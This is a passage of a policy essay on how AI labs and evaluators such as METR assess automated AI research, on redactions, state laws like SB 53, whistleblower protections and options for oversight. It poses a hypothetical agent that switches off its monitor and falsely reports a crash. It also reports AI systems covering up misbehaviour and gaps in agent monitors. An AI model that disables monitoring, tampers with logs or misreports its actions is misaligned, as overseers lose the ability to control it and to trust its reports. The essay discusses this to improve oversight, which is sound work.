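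Alder can still tell METR everything under a promise of confidentiality and keep its trade secret, because the owner of a secret only has to take reasonable steps to protect it. Alder loses the secret only if METR publishes it. Outsiders can therefore learn what they need without helping the company's rivals, but they cannot easily prove to anyone else that they have understood it correctly.

It is also not clear that every redaction fits the stated reason. Competitors would learn very little from a forecast that progress will triple by next summer about how to achieve that, but the public would learn a great deal about how much time governments have. Such a forecast might also embarrass a company, or move its share price when it is preparing to sell shares. A company that decides by itself what to remove can give the stated reason even when it has another motive, and METR could only report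 that something was missing.

METR has reasons to be polite to the companies it assesses. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR acknowledged that its work depends on good relationships with companies, and that this had affected the project's design, for example by letting participants leave silently. In the November report, it noted that it could lose access in future if it criticized redactions. It also disclosed that one member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. These disclosures make METR more credible, but they also show that few people understand this research without wanting something from the companies that do it.

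### The August report and the threshold

Anthropic's voluntary safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has a threshold for automated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes the two ways to meet it. The first is to have a model that could replace all of the company's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is for Anthropic to observe or expect as much progress in one year as it would have made in two, provided that automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling and the trend seems likely to bring even more acceleration.

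In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version, which gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and thought that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

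The public sentence was true if the 1.97 figure is right, but a reader would naturally have imagined about 1.5 and would not have guessed that the company thought it plausible that the threshold had been crossed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models as of July 15 was low. It also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, though most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned toward thinking they had not.

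METR had complained about these reports before. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the February report and agreed that Anthropic's models posed very little risk of this kind, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that was too small and too crudely worded to establish much, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR reached the same conclusion from other evidence, including its own tests.

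The next news came from documents written for investors. In its stock-market filing of October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later it added that this had already occurred, and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On November 6, Cotra concluded from METR's report that the company had already crossed it. On November 10, Anthropic wrote that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

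Relying on expectations makes sense because a benchmark trend shows faster progress only after the faster research has happened, so a company that waited for proof would always act late. But relying on expectations also makes the decision harder to check. An outsider can at least examine past scores, whereas a forecast depends on the forecaster's judgment, and Anthropic redacted forecasts from METR's report. Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when.

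Meeting the threshold did not stop Anthropic's AI development. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an earlier version of the policy committed the company to stop training a model past a certain point unless it could be sure the model was safe. Anthropic replaced that promise with more flexible responses, and one executive argued that it made no sense for the company to bind itself while competitors raced ahead. Its current plans include ambitious security research, systematic tests of whether its models are trustworthy, and detailed records of AI development. The policy also contains stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

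If METR's plausible date is right, 118 days passed between the crossing in July and the announcement in November. At twice the old pace, progress in that time would equal nearly eight months of progress at the old pace.

### Who can redact, delay or veto

On October 15, Anthropic announced longer-lasting arrangements in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It gave six METR employees much the same access as its own staff and compared the six to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. They have company equipment, a workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. It also works with SecureBio and Accenture. Evaluators other than METR have less access and fewer rights to publish.

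Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the November assessment, but that project began in August under terms that let it remove anything non-public. METR's next report will be a better test of the October terms. If Anthropic removes as much again, the word "narrow" in those terms will have done little to limit redactions.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements with four outside groups, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. It says in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays. Delays matter more in this field than elsewhere because a warning about a model is much less useful once the company has built the next one.

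Both companies can also end these arrangements. They have pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, either in a White House accord or in similar promises of their own, but no American law yet requires them to give METR access.

### What the state laws require

Three states have passed laws on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies in full to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines that roughly as the risk of an event in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion of damage, for instance by escaping its developer's control.

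SB 53 covers models that a company uses only internally, which makes it more relevant to automated research than a law about products. The published framework must explain how the company manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The company must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of these risks, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. The summaries are exempt from public-records requests, so the company can report to the state without disclosing them to rivals.

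The company can redact its public documents to protect trade secrets, but it must describe and justify what it removed and keep the full version for five years. These legal requirements did not apply to Anthropic's voluntary reports. In December 2025 the company published a separate framework to comply with SB 53 and described its scaling policy as voluntary, so California could not fine it merely for mishandling that policy's threshold.

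A company must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue and shortens the period to 72 hours, according to The Paypers (November 2026). A first violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

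None of this would have required Anthropic to report reaching its threshold as an incident in California. Most of the incidents SB 53 defines require an injury or a catastrophe, and faster research doesn't directly harm anyone. Anthropic might have mentioned it in the quarterly summary, but only officials would have seen that.

### What the laws catch when few people are watching

Suppose one of Alder's agents, told to finish a batch of experiments quickly, switches off the program that monitors it and reports that the monitor crashed. Even if nobody is hurt, this can be a critical safety incident under SB 53. The definition includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

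But Alder's 15 days start only when it discovers the incident. If the only trace is in a log that nobody reads, they may never start. At Anthropic, people review only about one in 2,000 of the transcripts that monitors flag. Automated systems choose which ones, so a serious case should be more likely to be reviewed, but the monitors may never flag an agent that hides its actions well.

The deadlines also assume that research moves at a human pace. If Cotra is right that each researcher now does ten days of work in one, a researcher can do what used to be five months of work in 15 days, and a month of work in 72 hours. Overall progress has only doubled, so a model would not go through five months' worth of change in 15 days. But an agent with a hidden fault could contribute to many experiments before the report arrives.

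Whistleblowers are meant to reveal what a company does not disclose. SB 53 protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state attorney general or a federal authority if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for such reports and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

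An engineer who trains models at Alder and whose job doesn't involve incidents is not a covered employee. General California law would protect her if she reported a suspected violation of law, but reckless research is often legal. New York's general whistleblower statute is better because it covers employees, former employees and independent contractors, whatever their job, who report what they reasonably believe is a substantial and specific danger to public safety. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill to protect current and former staff and contractors of AI developers.

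Trade-secret law makes an exception for some whistleblowers. The Defend Trade Secrets Act gives immunity to an individual who discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. The engineer could give the schedule to the attorney general if she thought Alder had used it illegally. She would not have this immunity if she only thought the research was dangerous.

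All these rules protect people who know about a problem. Ten years ago, a dangerous experiment would have needed several people to design, program, run and interpret it, and any of them could have objected. If Alder's agents do all four, perhaps one supervisor reads a summary the agents wrote. The law protects her if she speaks, but it can't replace the colleagues who could once have objected too. An agent doesn't need protection from dismissal, but no law gives it an official to report a problem to. Alder could let its agents report to the anonymous channel, but this would produce many false alarms, and an agent that had gone wrong would be the least likely to use it.

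### What could stand in for the researcher

The people who used to see the research could refuse to take part, remember what had happened, explain it to an outsider and take the blame. No single substitute does all of this, and each of the four below has a drawback.

A law could require a named officer to answer for automated research. Food safety law has something similar. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the criminal conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rodents in a company warehouse, although he had delegated sanitation to others. The government had to show that he had the authority to prevent or correct the problem, but not that he meant any harm. McCandlish already oversees Anthropic's scaling policy, but under the company's own rules.

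The money involved is trivial, but the officer might sign for research that nobody at the company understands, and the signature would then mean as little as gift authorship on a scientific paper. It would mean more if the officer certified a few things that one person can check, such as that a human approved each large training run and that no agent can edit its own logs. Even then, the company might appoint someone expendable to take the blame. Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's four assessors, proposed in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that companies set up an oversight board for their internal use of advanced models. Sharing responsibility among board members would make it harder for the company to sacrifice one person, but easier for it to avoid accountability by pointing to the board.

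Inspectors would rely on provenance records instead of researchers' memories. Anthropic's policy already includes a plan, called "eyes on everything", to record critical development work and use AI to look for suspicious behavior by insiders, both people and AI systems. A law could require every frontier developer to keep such records for several years. Mukherjee and Chang object that a perfect log does not reveal where an idea came from, but this matters much less here than in patent law, because an inspector wants to know what an agent did and who allowed it, rather than who deserves credit for the idea.

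A stronger objection is that a complete log of Alder's research would be the most valuable file in the company for a thief, because it contains the schedule, the thousands of failures that led to it and every instruction. Agents might also tamper with the log. METR warned in October that AI systems had begun to cover up evidence of misbehavior, and urged developers to treat monitoring tools as security-critical. In March, its staff had found new vulnerabilities in the systems that monitor agents at Anthropic, and they found more at OpenAI later in the year. Since Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, it may well have written parts of the software that monitors it. The records would have to go to a system that the agents can neither alter nor maintain, which means paying people to write and run it by hand.

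Inspectors with access to secrets would do the explaining. Anthropic compares them to bank examiners, but the differences are large. Bank examiners work for the government, and a bank cannot redact the report they send to their superiors. Regulators can order the bank to change its practices. In return, the law keeps most of what the examiners find hidden from the public and the bank's rivals.

METR used two and a half people for eleven weeks to answer one main question about one company, so a permanent inspectorate for several companies would need perhaps dozens of experts, whom the same companies are trying to hire. Each additional inspector would also increase the risk of secrets leaking. METR reported in August that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public AI models and had later probed its systems, though it believed they had obtained nothing sensitive. Confidential inspection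 would also require the public to trust officials instead of METR, and some people would trust officials no more than they trust METR.

Congress could obtain the evidence without creating an inspectorate. The journalist Kelsey Piper has proposed that it subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz supports the proposal. That could happen this year, and it would show whether the redactions hid anything alarming. But members of Congress can make public what they obtain. A subpoena also produces only one batch of documents about the past, and a committee might lose interest before the next model arrives.

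The last possibility is to place duties on the company regardless of what its staff knew. Export controls already work this way for civil penalties, as does part of securities law. If a company sells shares under a registration statement that contains a materially false claim, the buyers can recover from the company even if nobody there knew the claim was false. Directors can defend themselves only by showing that they investigated properly. By contrast, SB 53 excuses a false statement about catastrophic risk if the company made it reasonably and in good faith. This difference may help explain why Anthropic's plainest statement about its threshold appeared in a filing for investors.

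For safety incidents, such a rule could start the reporting deadline when a company's systems record the evidence, not when a person discovers it. Alder could no longer protect itself by leaving logs unread. The cost would depend on how much it had to read. Suppose monitors flag 100,000 transcripts a week, as they do at Anthropic, and a reviewer needs five minutes for each:

100,000 transcripts × 5 minutes ≈ 8,300 hours a week, or about 208 full-time reviewers

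At $200,000 each, the reviewers would cost about $42 million a year, which Anthropic could afford but a smaller developer might not. If the duty covered only the most serious 1%, two reviewers would be enough.

Companies would object that they would be punished for missing things no reasonable person could have found, and that they would protect themselves by reporting everything. If each developer sent an emergency office a thousand reports a week, its staff would soon stop reading them too. Limiting the duty to the worst cases would avoid this, but an AI monitor would then decide which cases are the worst. Companies would have an incentive to choose a monitor that flags little, unless the law also required outsiders to try to get past it, as METR's staff did at Anthropic and OpenAI.
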